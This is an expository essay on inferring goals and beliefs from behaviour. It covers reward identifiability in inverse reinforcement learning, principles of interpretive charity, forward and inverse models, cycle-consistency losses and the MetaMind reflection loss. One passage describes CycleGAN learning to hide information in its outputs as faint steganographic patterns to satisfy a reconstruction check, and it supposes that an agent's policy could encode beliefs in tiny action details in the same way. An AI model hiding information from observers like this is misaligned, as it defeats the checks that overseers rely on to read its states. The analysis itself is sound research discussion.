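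### When the model of choice is wrong

So far, the observer has known the rule by which the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate call this rule a behavioural model, and they also ask how wrong the observer's assumed rule can be before the inferred reward is wrong. An observer who assumes the softmax rule and only wants to find the best policy can tolerate a fairly large error, as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, only the value of β may be wrong, because a wrong β just multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. An observer who assumes perfect optimality cannot tolerate any error in the rule.

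Errors about the discount factor or the transition function are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either can produce a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. If the agent is mistaken about how the world works and the observer assumes it isn't, the observer has the transition function wrong. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for small errors in the observed policy, but that proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. Experiments are less discouraging. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors, but found that improving the model reduced them.

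The exponential discounting used so far, with the same γ at every step, is probably the wrong model of people's patience. Research in psychology and economics suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away, so their preferences can reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

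The person's behaviour depends on how they handle the reversal. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that they would go home too, so they never buy the membership. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and perfect rationality would have to conclude that the naïve person enjoys buying gym memberships, because nothing else could justify the purchase. The observer might also decide that the sophisticated person does not care about being fit.

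Knowing the right discounting rule would not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate show that, for softmax versions of the naïve and the sophisticated person, behaviour determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. They also show that this is usually not enough to infer what the person would do if they discounted exponentially. In nearly every environment with time-limited episodes, another reward function fits the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. This is a problem for anyone trying to help the gym member by inferring what a more consistent version of them would choose.

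### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent makes decisions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

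Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof is that, for every reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy.

Three extreme combinations of goals and rationality each reproduce the commuter's policy exactly. She may be a perfect maximiser who gets a point for each move she makes and nothing for any other. She may be a perfect minimiser who loses a point for each of those moves and always picks the worst option. Or she may be indifferent to everything and walk through the park out of habit.

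The reversal also works on plausible explanations. If her walks can be explained by her liking parks and planning fairly well, they can also be explained by her hating parks and planning correspondingly badly. A planner p with reward R gives the same policy as the planner −p with reward −R, where −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. These two explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so no observation of her behaviour can separate them, whereas seeing the same agent in suitably varied environments can reduce ordinary reward ambiguity.

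Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show how badly someone who wants to help her could do. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest split is not the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not favour "she likes parks and plans fairly well" over the strange alternatives when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

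Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three extreme splits are almost as simple as the policy, because each adds only a few lines of code to it. For example, the program for the indifferent commuter contains her policy and a reward of zero. Negating both the planner and the reward also adds very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a sensible split from its reversal either.

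The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is that a sensible split is more complex than the extreme ones. A sensible split has to specify, for every decision, how far it fell short of what the person wanted. One example they give is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would include many quantities like the strength of this effect for each good, and Armstrong and Mindermann think the policy alone does not determine them.

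As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for a policy is 10,000 bits long, an extreme split adds 50 bits and a sensible one adds 500. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the extreme split by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁰. Both splits predict the behaviour perfectly, so more data would not change the ratio.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language designed to favour it, the sensible split could be the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Anyone who picked a language because it favoured sensible splits would already have to know which splits were sensible.

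Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if programs are penalised for running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme splits, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a commuter who is indifferent in half of all situations and a perfect maximiser in the other half.

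### Normative assumptions and the principle of charity

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

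One candidate assumption is that people are close to softmax-rational, with departures that can be learned. Another is that people plan in the same way across tasks, so their planning can be studied in tasks where their reward is known. Researchers have tried to learn the planner from data in these ways. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, met significant practical difficulties.

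A third candidate treats apparent biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Looking inside an agent doesn't tell us its goal unless we already know what its internal parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could explain her call. If we could read her decision procedure, we might see whether she calls when she expects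 to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her estimate of her chance of winning, and a label on that part might be wrong. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for a human Alice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave.

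Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Neil Wilson introduced the term in 1959 for the rule that we should take a name to refer to whatever would make the most of the speaker's statements true. Quine used a similar idea in his work on translation. Davidson thought charity was required, because if we could not interpret a creature as mostly right and mostly coherent, we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs at all.

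Assuming that the commuter is rational excludes two of the three extreme splits, because the perfect minimiser always acts against her own interests and the indifferent commuter has no reason to do anything. It does not exclude the perfect maximiser, who never makes a mistake. Excluding her requires a further assumption about what people want, that hardly anyone values a move just because it is the one they were going to make. Lewis kept these two requirements separate and used the name "charity" only for the second, that Karl's beliefs and desires should suit the life he has led.

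Too much charity is also a mistake. The most charitable explanation of the naïve gym member is that they wanted a membership and got one, but this ignores their failure to do what they had planned. Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity" in 1973 partly to deal with this kind of problem. Under this principle, the interpreter should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. This allows for errors the interpreter would also have made, such as overestimating one's future willpower. It is probably the philosophical principle closest to the assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann think people share.

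They also cite evidence that people only partly share these assumptions. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Asking the gym member which decision was the mistake might not settle the matter either, since people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

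## How the reconstruction check works

If other people's minds work much like the interpreter's own, as Grandy's principle of humanity assumes, the interpreter already has a forward model of them. The interpreter can imagine what they themselves would do with a certain belief and goal, and compare that with what the other person did. Philosophers have proposed that people make this comparison mentally. Engineers built similar comparisons into machines that learn to control movement or translate images. MetaMind applies one to an artificial agent's guesses about its own mental states.

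### Trying out someone else's reasons

The two main accounts of how people understand one another are "theory theory" and simulation theory. According to theory theory, people hold a rough theory of the mind, with laws connecting beliefs and desires to decisions, and reason from it much as a physicist reasons about electrons. According to simulation theory, people can do without these laws by using their own decision-making. For example, to predict a chess opponent's next move, you pretend to have her beliefs and preferences, choose a move, and attribute it to her instead of playing it.

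In a 1982 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who shared a limousine, got stuck in traffic and reached the airport half an hour late. One learned that his flight had left on time, the other that his had left only five minutes earlier. Of the people who read the story, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. A theory theorist has to suppose that they applied some psychological law, perhaps without realising it, while a simulation theorist can say that they imagined being each man.

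In 1998 the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman described how an observer could also use simulation to work back from an action to a goal. The observer guesses a goal, pretends to have it, adds suitable beliefs about what the action would achieve, and sees what she would decide to do. If her decision matches the action she observed, she concludes that the other person had that goal. For example, an observer who sees the student walk past the Korean food truck might pretend to want Mexican food and to expect the Mexican truck behind the building. She would then decide to go round the building, as he did. If she pretended to like Korean food best, she would decide to stop at the Korean truck, so she would reject that guess.

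The observer's decision-making runs only forwards, from goals to actions, so she can infer a goal from an action only by guessing and testing. The account does not explain where good guesses come from. It also requires her decision-making to work the same way on pretend beliefs and desires as on real ones. Gallese and Goldman cited good evidence that imagined seeing and moving resemble real seeing and moving, but only informal evidence of a similar resemblance for beliefs and desires. The observer must also resemble the other person. An observer who always keeps resolutions might test the right goal for the naïve gym member and reject it, because she would have exercised if she had that goal.

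Gallese and Goldman conjectured that mirror neurons might carry out a primitive version of this process. These cells in a monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so. Even if the conjecture is right, the monkey would recover only a plan for a movement, not a belief or a more distant goal.

### Learning from a failed test

Guessing and testing is slow if each failure shows only that the guess was wrong. In 1992 Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart published a method that uses the size and direction of each error to improve the next guess. They were working on motor control, where a machine has to find a command that produces a desired result.

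Suppose we try random commands, record the results, and train a neural network to map each result back to its command. Hoffmann (2005), in *Feed-forward networks as internal models*, explains that this fails when different commands have the same result, because the network averages over those commands and the average may have a different result. For example, if we ignore air resistance, a ball thrown at 30° lands as far away as one thrown at the same speed at 60°. A network trained on both throws would tend towards 45°, which sends the ball about 15% further.

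Jordan and Rumelhart first train a forward model, which learns the effects of commands by observing them. The machine can often do this before it has learned to control anything, because the forward model depends only on the dynamics of the system being controlled, as *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* points out. They then connect it to an inverse network, which receives the desired result and outputs a command. The forward model predicts the command's effect, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the desired result. The forward model's weights (its adjustable numbers) stay fixed, so only the inverse network changes.

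Let t be the desired result, y the predicted result, u the command and w a weight in the inverse network. If the error is J = ½(t − y)², then

∂J/∂w = −(t − y) · ∂y/∂u · ∂u/∂w.

The middle factor comes from the forward model and gives the effect of a small change in the command. Suppose the ball's range is 10 × sin 2u metres, where u is the angle, and the target is 8.66 metres away. If the network outputs 40°, the ball would go 9.85 metres. In the forward model, lowering the angle shortens the throw, so training moves the output towards 30°. An output of 50° would also send the ball 9.85 metres, but from there raising the angle shortens the throw, so training moves the output towards 60°.

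Both answers hit the target, and the one the network learns depends on where it started. Vijayakumar writes in the lecture notes *Learning with Distal Teachers* that the network has to pick one of many solutions and make sure it is valid. Getting a particular solution requires another criterion, such as a penalty for large commands, which would favour 30° here. A thrower can use either angle, but an observer who wants to know what somebody actually believed needs more than a belief that would have produced the action.

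### A round trip without a trusted model

Jordan and Rumelhart's forward model learns from real results before it trains the inverse network. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) train both directions together in CycleGAN, the system they describe in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN can learn to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras from a separate collection of each, without matching pairs.

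One network, G, turns horses into zebras. Another network, called a discriminator, tries to tell G's output from real zebra photographs, and G learns to fool it. This "adversarial loss" makes the output look like zebras, but it does not tie each output to its input. G could turn every horse into a convincing picture of some unrelated zebra in a different field. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a second translator, F, from zebras to horses, and penalise the pair when a round trip does not return the original picture:

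L_cyc(G, F) = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁.

Here x is a horse photograph, y is a zebra photograph, E means the average over photographs, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between two images. The first term covers the trip from horse to zebra and back, and the second covers the trip from zebra to horse and back. The full objective adds the adversarial losses for both translators to 10 times this cycle loss. Zhu and colleagues found in experiments that good results required both the adversarial and cycle losses, and that a round trip in only one direction did not constrain the training enough. They claimed that the cycle loss reduces the range of possible translations, but not that it leaves only one.

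Human translators had long checked their work by translating it back into the original language. Computer vision researchers had used a similar check for decades, tracking a point forwards through a video and then backwards to see whether it returned to its starting place.

Researchers still use round trips to check finished work. In *MAS-Bai* (2026), a system translates Bai, a language of southwestern China, into Chinese, and a second model translates the draft back. If the result scores at least 0.85 for similarity to the original sentence, the system accepts the draft. Otherwise it revises the draft up to three times and returns the best-scoring version if none reaches the threshold. The paper treats the score as only a rough sign of reliability.

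Other systems use the round trip for training. *CycleCap* (2026) trains a model to caption pictures by having another model redraw each picture from its caption, and *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses back-translation to train translation models for languages with few translated texts. In *Variational Inference for Cyclic Learning*, Zou and Hao (2026) offer a general theory of such training, which treats each mapping as a conditional probability and derives the cycle objective from a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

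### The agent's own records

MetaMind also uses the round trip for training, but here it runs from an action to a mental state and back. The agent first learns a forward world model from its own experience, without other agents. At each step t, an encoder combines the agent's observation oₜ with its goal g to produce a belief bₜ. The rest of the world model predicts the next belief, the reward and the longer-term value of each action. The agent also learns a policy π, which suggests an action from a belief and a goal.

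A "belief" here is a learned list of numbers, which need not be probabilities, unlike the student's beliefs about the far parking spot. It also depends on the goal, so two agents that see the same thing but want different things may have different beliefs. Belief and goal are therefore less separate than in the café example, where either could change while the other stayed the same.

A planner chooses the agent's actions, starting from the policy's output. It simulates the results of many possible action sequences and searches for the one with the highest predicted total reward. The agent performs the first action of that sequence and then plans again.

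Two inverse networks work in the opposite direction. The goal network Ψ estimates the goal from the agent's earlier actions and the previous estimate of the goal. The belief network Ω estimates the belief from the current action and the estimated goal. With hats to mark the estimates,

ĝₜ = Ψ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁; ĝₜ₋₁) and b̂ₜ = Ω(aₜ, ĝₜ).

During this training the agent knows its own goal and can store its own beliefs, so it has the right answers. The inverse loss compares the estimates with them. In slightly simplified notation,

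L_inv(θ) = E[Σ (‖ĝₜ − g‖² + ‖b̂ₜ − bₜ‖²)],

where the sum runs over time steps, E is the average over recorded episodes, and θ stands for the weights of the two inverse networks. The squared bars mean the sum of squared differences between two strings of numbers. When the belief estimate is wrong, training corrects the belief network but does not pass the error back into the goal network.

Wang and colleagues call the method "self-supervised" because the answers come from the agent rather than a human labeller, but the networks still learn from known mental states. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, take a similar approach with simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and believes that certain places are closed. A neural network learns to infer both from the pedestrians' routes,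 using the simulator's records as the right answers. A change of habit is a useful clue, since a pedestrian who stops going to a favourite place may believe it has closed.

### Regenerating the action

The reflection loss is the reconstruction check. It feeds the estimated belief and goal to the agent's own policy and compares the regenerated action with the one the agent took:

L_ref(θ) = E[Σ ‖π(b̂ₜ, ĝₜ) − aₜ‖²].

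Wang and colleagues write this loss as a function of θ alone, so it is meant to train the inverse networks and leave the policy unchanged, as in Jordan and Rumelhart's method. The policy corresponds to their forward model, the original action to the desired result, and the inferred mental state to the command.

Some round-trip systems let the reconstruction error change the forward model. *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (2026) trains a model of the plasma at the edge of a fusion device together with an approximate inverse, to test whether the cycle improves the forward predictions as well. Doing the same in MetaMind would change the agent's policy to suit the explanations, so the reconstruction error could shrink even if the explanations had not improved.

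For example, a delivery robot is driving to a charging station. Its goal is a number for how much it wants to recharge, its belief is the probability that the charger is free, and its policy is to drive at a speed equal to the goal times the belief. The robot has a goal of 5 and a belief of 0.8, so it drives at speed 4. The goal network estimates a goal of 4 from the robot's earlier actions. The belief network, which is still learning, uses that estimate and the current speed to estimate a belief of 0.9. The policy then multiplies the two estimates to regenerate a speed of 3.6.

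| | Recorded | Estimated or regenerated | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Belief | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Speed | 4 | 3.6 | 0.16 |

The first two errors make up the inverse loss for this step, and the third is the reflection loss. The regenerated speed is too low, and raising either estimate would correct it. Raising the goal estimate would bring it closer to the recorded goal, but raising the belief estimate would take it further from the recorded belief. If the networks estimated a goal of 4 and a belief of 1, the reflection loss would be zero. The inverse loss would still be 1.04, and only the inverse loss would move the estimates towards 5 and 0.8.

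The recorded action comes from the planner, while the regenerated one comes straight from the policy, and the two can differ. Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 4 but the planner selects 4.2 as slightly better. The true goal and belief still regenerate 4, leaving a squared error of 0.04, whereas a goal of 5.25 with the same belief regenerates 4.2 exactly. The reflection loss would then be lower for the wrong explanation. How much this matters depends on how closely the policy has learned to match the planner.

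Wang and colleagues give the inverse loss a weight of 0.5 and the reflection loss a weight of 0.1, so the recorded answers probably have more influence than the reconstruction, although this also depends on the size of the errors. How they used the reflection loss is less clear, because their training algorithm updates the inverse networks with the inverse loss and does not mention the reflection loss. They also do not compare MetaMind with a version that lacks the reflection loss, as Zhu and colleagues did for the cycle loss, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much the reconstruction check contributes.

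The reflection loss may not be enough by itself. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a network that explains computer-generated proofs of correctness in English, and a second network that rebuilds each certificate from the explanation. Without example explanations to learn from, the first network writes gibberish, the second learns nothing useful from it, and training fails. MetaMind would not fail in the same way, because its policy learns separately. But without the recorded answers, its inverse networks could learn to output any numbers that made the policy produce the right action.

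Wang and colleagues describe the reflection loss as both a training signal and a diagnostic tool. They set no threshold above which the agent would reject an explanation, so the loss is not a filter like the one in *MAS-Bai*. A poor reconstruction only changes the inverse networks during training, whereas an observer in Gallese and Goldman's account would discard the guess and try another.

### What the inverse networks do not see

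The inverse networks receive actions but not observations. The agent uses its observation to form its belief, but the belief network has to recover that belief from the action and the estimated goal. Baker and colleagues' model of the student, by contrast, includes what he can see from each point on his path. If the animation showed only his steps, without the building or the trucks, we could see that he went one way and then came back, but not that he turned round when he saw the Lebanese truck.

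The belief network must produce the same output whenever the current action and the estimated goal are the same, even if the agent had seen and believed different things. Some information about past observations may reach the network through the goal estimate, which depends on earlier actions. But this estimate is supposed to match a goal that stays fixed throughout the episode, so it is poorly suited to carrying beliefs that change from one step to the next.

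The problem of the 45° throw arises here too. Suppose a different robot stays put when it is sure the charger is free, because there is no hurry, and when it is sure the charger is occupied, because there is no point in going. It goes to look only when it is unsure. If it holds the two certain beliefs equally often when it stays put, the inverse loss is lowest when the belief network outputs 0.5, but a robot with a belief of 0.5 would go and look.

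The reflection loss would penalize this mistake, because the estimated belief regenerates the wrong action. It would push the estimate away from 0.5, while the inverse loss would pull it back, and the result would depend on their weights. Reconstruction checks are good at detecting this kind of mistake, and Jordan and Rumelhart used a forward model for the same reason. The check cannot determine whether the robot thought the charger was free or occupied, because both beliefs regenerate the same action.

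### "Behaviorally identifiable"

Wang and colleagues write that the purpose of the reflection loss is "to make the inverse inference behaviorally identifiable". Read literally, this would mean that only one combination of belief and goal regenerates the behaviour, so the policy would have to produce a different action, or at least a different sequence of actions, for every combination.

The charging robot's policy does not do this, since a goal of 4 with a belief of 1 gives the same speed as a goal of 5 with a belief of 0.8. MetaMind's policy is unlikely to do it either, because its inverse networks represent a belief by 128 numbers. If an action consists of fewer numbers, a continuous policy must give the same action for many different beliefs. The goal may stay fixed over a longer sequence of actions, but each new action adds another belief to estimate.

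The phrase could also have a weaker meaning, in which explanations count as the same if they regenerate the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they write that the loss makes the inferred states "behaviorally sufficient", meaning that they would be enough to produce the behaviour. This might be all that an agent needs if it only has to predict familiar behaviour. But under this reading, the two café agents would have the same mental state until they learned that both cafés were open, even though one prefers A and the other prefers B.

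A third possibility is that the claim concerns only the goal. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, behaviour is enough to identify the right goal from a known list. The proof does not show that the belief is unique.

On any of these readings, a loss function alone cannot make a mental state identifiable. It can help a network find an explanation that fits, but it does not change which explanations predict the same behaviour. Doering and colleagues are more cautious. They do not claim that behaviour alone identifies mental states, and they say they can check their model's answers only because the simulator provides the true ones. MetaMind also learns from true answers, but the agent has records only of its own beliefs and goals. These records enter training through the inverse loss, not the reconstruction.

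## What an exact reconstruction leaves undecided

The reflection loss depends on the inferred belief and goal only through the action that they regenerate. If the policy produces the same action from two different combinations of belief and goal, both get the same loss. The loss is zero for every combination in the set

S(a) = {(b, g) : π(b, g) = a},

where a is the recorded action. If the agent followed its policy, the true belief and goal are in this set, but so is every false combination that would have led to the same action.

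More training would not narrow the set, because the reflection loss stops changing the inverse networks once they reach any combination in it. The slope of the squared error with respect to the inferred belief is 2(π(b̂, ĝ) − a) · ∂π/∂b̂, and π(b̂, ĝ) − a is zero throughout S(a).

The check does exclude combinations outside the set. The delivery robot's speed equals its goal times its belief, so at speed 4 a goal of 3 would need a belief of 1.33. The check rules that goal out if the belief network can output only probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If the robot later drives at speed 4.9 with the same goal, every goal below 4.9 is ruled out too. The robot's real goal is 5, but a goal of 10 still fits both speeds, with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.49.

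In the café example, both explanations give café A a probability of 0.71, so they regenerate the agent's choices equally well. Both therefore pass the check, even though the agent prefers A in one and B in the other.

### What the check contributes

The robot that stays put whenever it is certain shows how the weights on the two losses affect the guess. In a simple version, its belief is −1 (the charger is occupied) or +1 (the charger is free), with equal chance, and its action is the square of its belief. The action is therefore always 1. If the belief network outputs b, its average squared error is

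½(b − 1)² + ½(b + 1)² = b² + 1,

which is lowest at b = 0, a guess that regenerates an action of 0.

Adding the reconstruction error gives a total loss of

w_inv(b² + 1) + w_ref(b² − 1)²,

where w_inv and w_ref are the weights on the two errors. The best guess satisfies b² = 1 − w_inv/(2w_ref) when the right side is positive, and is 0 otherwise. The table keeps w_inv at 0.5.

| Weight on reconstruction | Best guess | Average squared error in the belief | Squared error in the action |
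|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ±0.71 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | ±0.87 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 10 | ±0.99 | 1.98 | 0.0006 |

As the weight on reconstruction grows, the guess approaches a belief that the robot could have had. The average squared error in the belief nearly doubles, because a guess close to +1 is badly wrong half the time. But that guess is almost exactly right the other half of the time, whereas a guess of 0 is always wrong.

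Both errors depend on b only through b², so +0.87 and −0.87 score the same however the errors are weighted. The sign a network learns would depend on its random starting weights, not on what the robot believed.

The weights that Wang and colleagues list for MetaMind, 0.5 and 0.1, would leave this guess at 0. MetaMind itself may behave differently, because the effect of a weight depends on the units. If we measured the robot's actions in units a tenth of the size, the squared error in the action would be 100 times larger. A weight of 0.1 would then work like a weight of 10, and the best guess would be ±0.99.

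### Two round trips

In the squared-belief example, the round trip from behaviour to a mental state and back can be perfect. An action of 1 leads to a guess of +1, which regenerates an action of 1. A round trip that starts from the mental state goes wrong half the time, because a belief of −1 leads to an action of 1 and then to a guess of +1. The average squared error is 2. Guessing 0 would reduce it to 1, the lowest possible value.

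In general, the lowest possible error for the trip from belief to action and back is the variance of the belief given the network's input, averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the input determines the belief. Any error that remains after the best possible training therefore measures how ambiguous the belief is. The trip from behaviour to behaviour can have zero error despite this ambiguity.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *ALICE*, express the difference between the two trips using conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing when we know another. They measure cycle loss as the average negative log probability of recovering the starting point, and prove that it cannot be lower than the conditional entropy of the starting point given the halfway point. In the example, the belief determines the action, so the trip from behaviour to belief and back can have zero loss.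 The action leaves one bit of uncertainty about the belief, as much as a fair coin toss, so no inverse network can bring the loss for the trip from belief to behaviour and back below one bit.

MetaMind's inverse loss measures this other trip by comparing the belief that led to an action with the belief the network infers from that action. A low reflection loss with an inverse loss that stays high would therefore suggest ambiguity but not prove it, since a network that is too small or undertrained also makes errors. A more direct test would compare the beliefs the agent recorded on occasions when it took nearly the same action with the same goal. Wang and colleagues report how often their agents win battles in a video game and how long the agents take to identify a goal, but not how accurately they recover beliefs.

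Doering and colleagues' network was right 76.1% of the time about whether a simulated pedestrian believed a place was open, but pedestrians believed that most places were open. For the places they believed closed, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of such beliefs it found with the share of its claims that were correct, was only 33.3%. Removing the belief part of the network changed its accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of behaviour were therefore almost no evidence that the network had the beliefs right.

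Some of the error came from the training procedure. The F1 score reached 40.4% early on, then fell as training concentrated on predicting destinations. Ambiguity probably accounts for some of the rest, since a pedestrian who never eats on campus behaves the same whether or not they think the canteen is closed.

### Forcing both trips to succeed

CycleGAN's training penalises errors in both round trips. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fork or Fail*, point out that this assumes a roughly one-to-one match between the two kinds of data. If several originals share one correct translation, large reconstruction errors can spoil the training.

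A network may also avoid those errors by hiding information in its output. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, but the network could rebuild the photographs from the maps it made. It had learned to encode the missing details in those maps as a faint pattern that people can barely see. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020), a study of thigh scans, argues that when a correct translation removes information, the usual cycle loss forces the network to leave unwanted traces of the original in its output. The study changes the loss to avoid this.

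Something similar could happen to an agent if training changed its policy to make its beliefs easier to recover. The delivery robot might learn to drive at 4.01 instead of 4 when it held a certain belief, so that the inverse network could read the belief from the second decimal place. The belief would be recoverable only because training had added this code to the robot's driving. MetaMind avoids this because the inverse loss updates only the inverse networks.

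Guo and colleagues add a hidden variable for the information lost in translation. In the squared-belief example, that would be the sign. A network given only an action of 1 could then draw the sign at random and output +1 on some occasions and −1 on others, which would fairly represent what the action reveals. MetaMind's belief network instead gives a single answer.

Adding a random input is not enough to make a network produce varied outputs. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) explains that the ordinary cycle loss encourages the network to ignore the random input, because any variation in the output makes the original input harder to reconstruct. The network then learns an arbitrary one-to-one mapping.

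### Swapped labels

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the inverse networks learn. If training adjusts both maps together, reconstruction leaves much more undecided. Let E be the map from behaviour to hidden states, D the map from hidden states back to behaviour, and φ any invertible recoding of the hidden states. Replace E with a map that applies E and then φ, and replace D with a map that applies φ⁻¹ and then D. For any behaviour a,

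D(φ⁻¹(φ(E(a)))) = D(E(a)),

so every reconstruction stays the same.

For example, φ could swap the number for the robot's belief that the charger is free with the number for how much it wants to recharge. The recoded policy would swap them back before choosing a speed, so the robot's behaviour would not change. But anyone who read the number stored in the belief's place would get how much the robot wants to recharge.

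The two codings differ only in their labels, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to read or change a particular state. Doering and colleagues marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's inferred beliefs, and the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go there fell. They needed to know the coding to know which number to change.

Li and colleagues give the smallest possible case, with two data points and two hidden codes. The first data point can go with either code, and the second goes with the other. Both pairings reconstruct the data perfectly, and only an example of a correct pair can show which pairing is right.

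Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, worked out all the exact solutions for CycleGAN. CycleGAN's adversarial losses rule out some recodings, because the translated images must still match the real ones in kind and frequency. Suppose the translators G and F have zero loss, and φ rearranges the images in the first collection without changing how common each kind is. If we apply φ before G and φ⁻¹ after F, the loss is still zero. Moriakov and colleagues also proved that any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement.

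The solution is therefore unique only if the sole rearrangement is the one that changes nothing. Moriakov and colleagues show that other rearrangements exist whenever the images vary continuously, as photographs do in lighting and object size. They also exist if two images are equally common, since φ can swap them.

Networks can learn such rearrangements in practice. When CycleGAN was trained to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, it permuted them, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, and the reverse translation changed them back. Ten digits have 3,628,800 possible permutations, and if the digits are equally common, the cycle and adversarial losses do not favour the right one, which leaves every digit unchanged.

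One remedy is an identity loss, which penalises a translator for altering an image more than necessary. Moriakov and colleagues tested it on translations between two types of brain scan, and compared each translation with its mirror image. Without the identity loss, CycleGAN's total loss was 0.83 for the translations and only slightly higher, 1.01, for the mirror images. On a standard measure of similarity to the true scans, however, the translations scored 23.8 decibels and the mirror images only 15.4. With the identity loss, the total loss was 0.46 for the translations and 2.31 for the mirror images, a large enough gap to clearly distinguish the right orientation. The translations' similarity to the true scans rose only to 24.6 decibels.

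CycleGAN often produces sensible translations anyway, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks is a major reason. They still advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of images in critical tasks such as medical imaging. We cannot use an identity loss for mental states, because a belief and an action are different kinds of thing and cannot be compared number by number.

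### Hidden layers named after mental states

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by the team behind the pedestrian study, used a network with three layers of hidden numbers named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The layers were trained only through reconstruction and predicting where simulated walkers were going on a campus map with 3,185 locations. After a quarter of the route, the network's Brier score, a squared error for probabilities where 0 is perfect, was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for the best competing method. But the researchers acknowledge that the hidden layers "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states".

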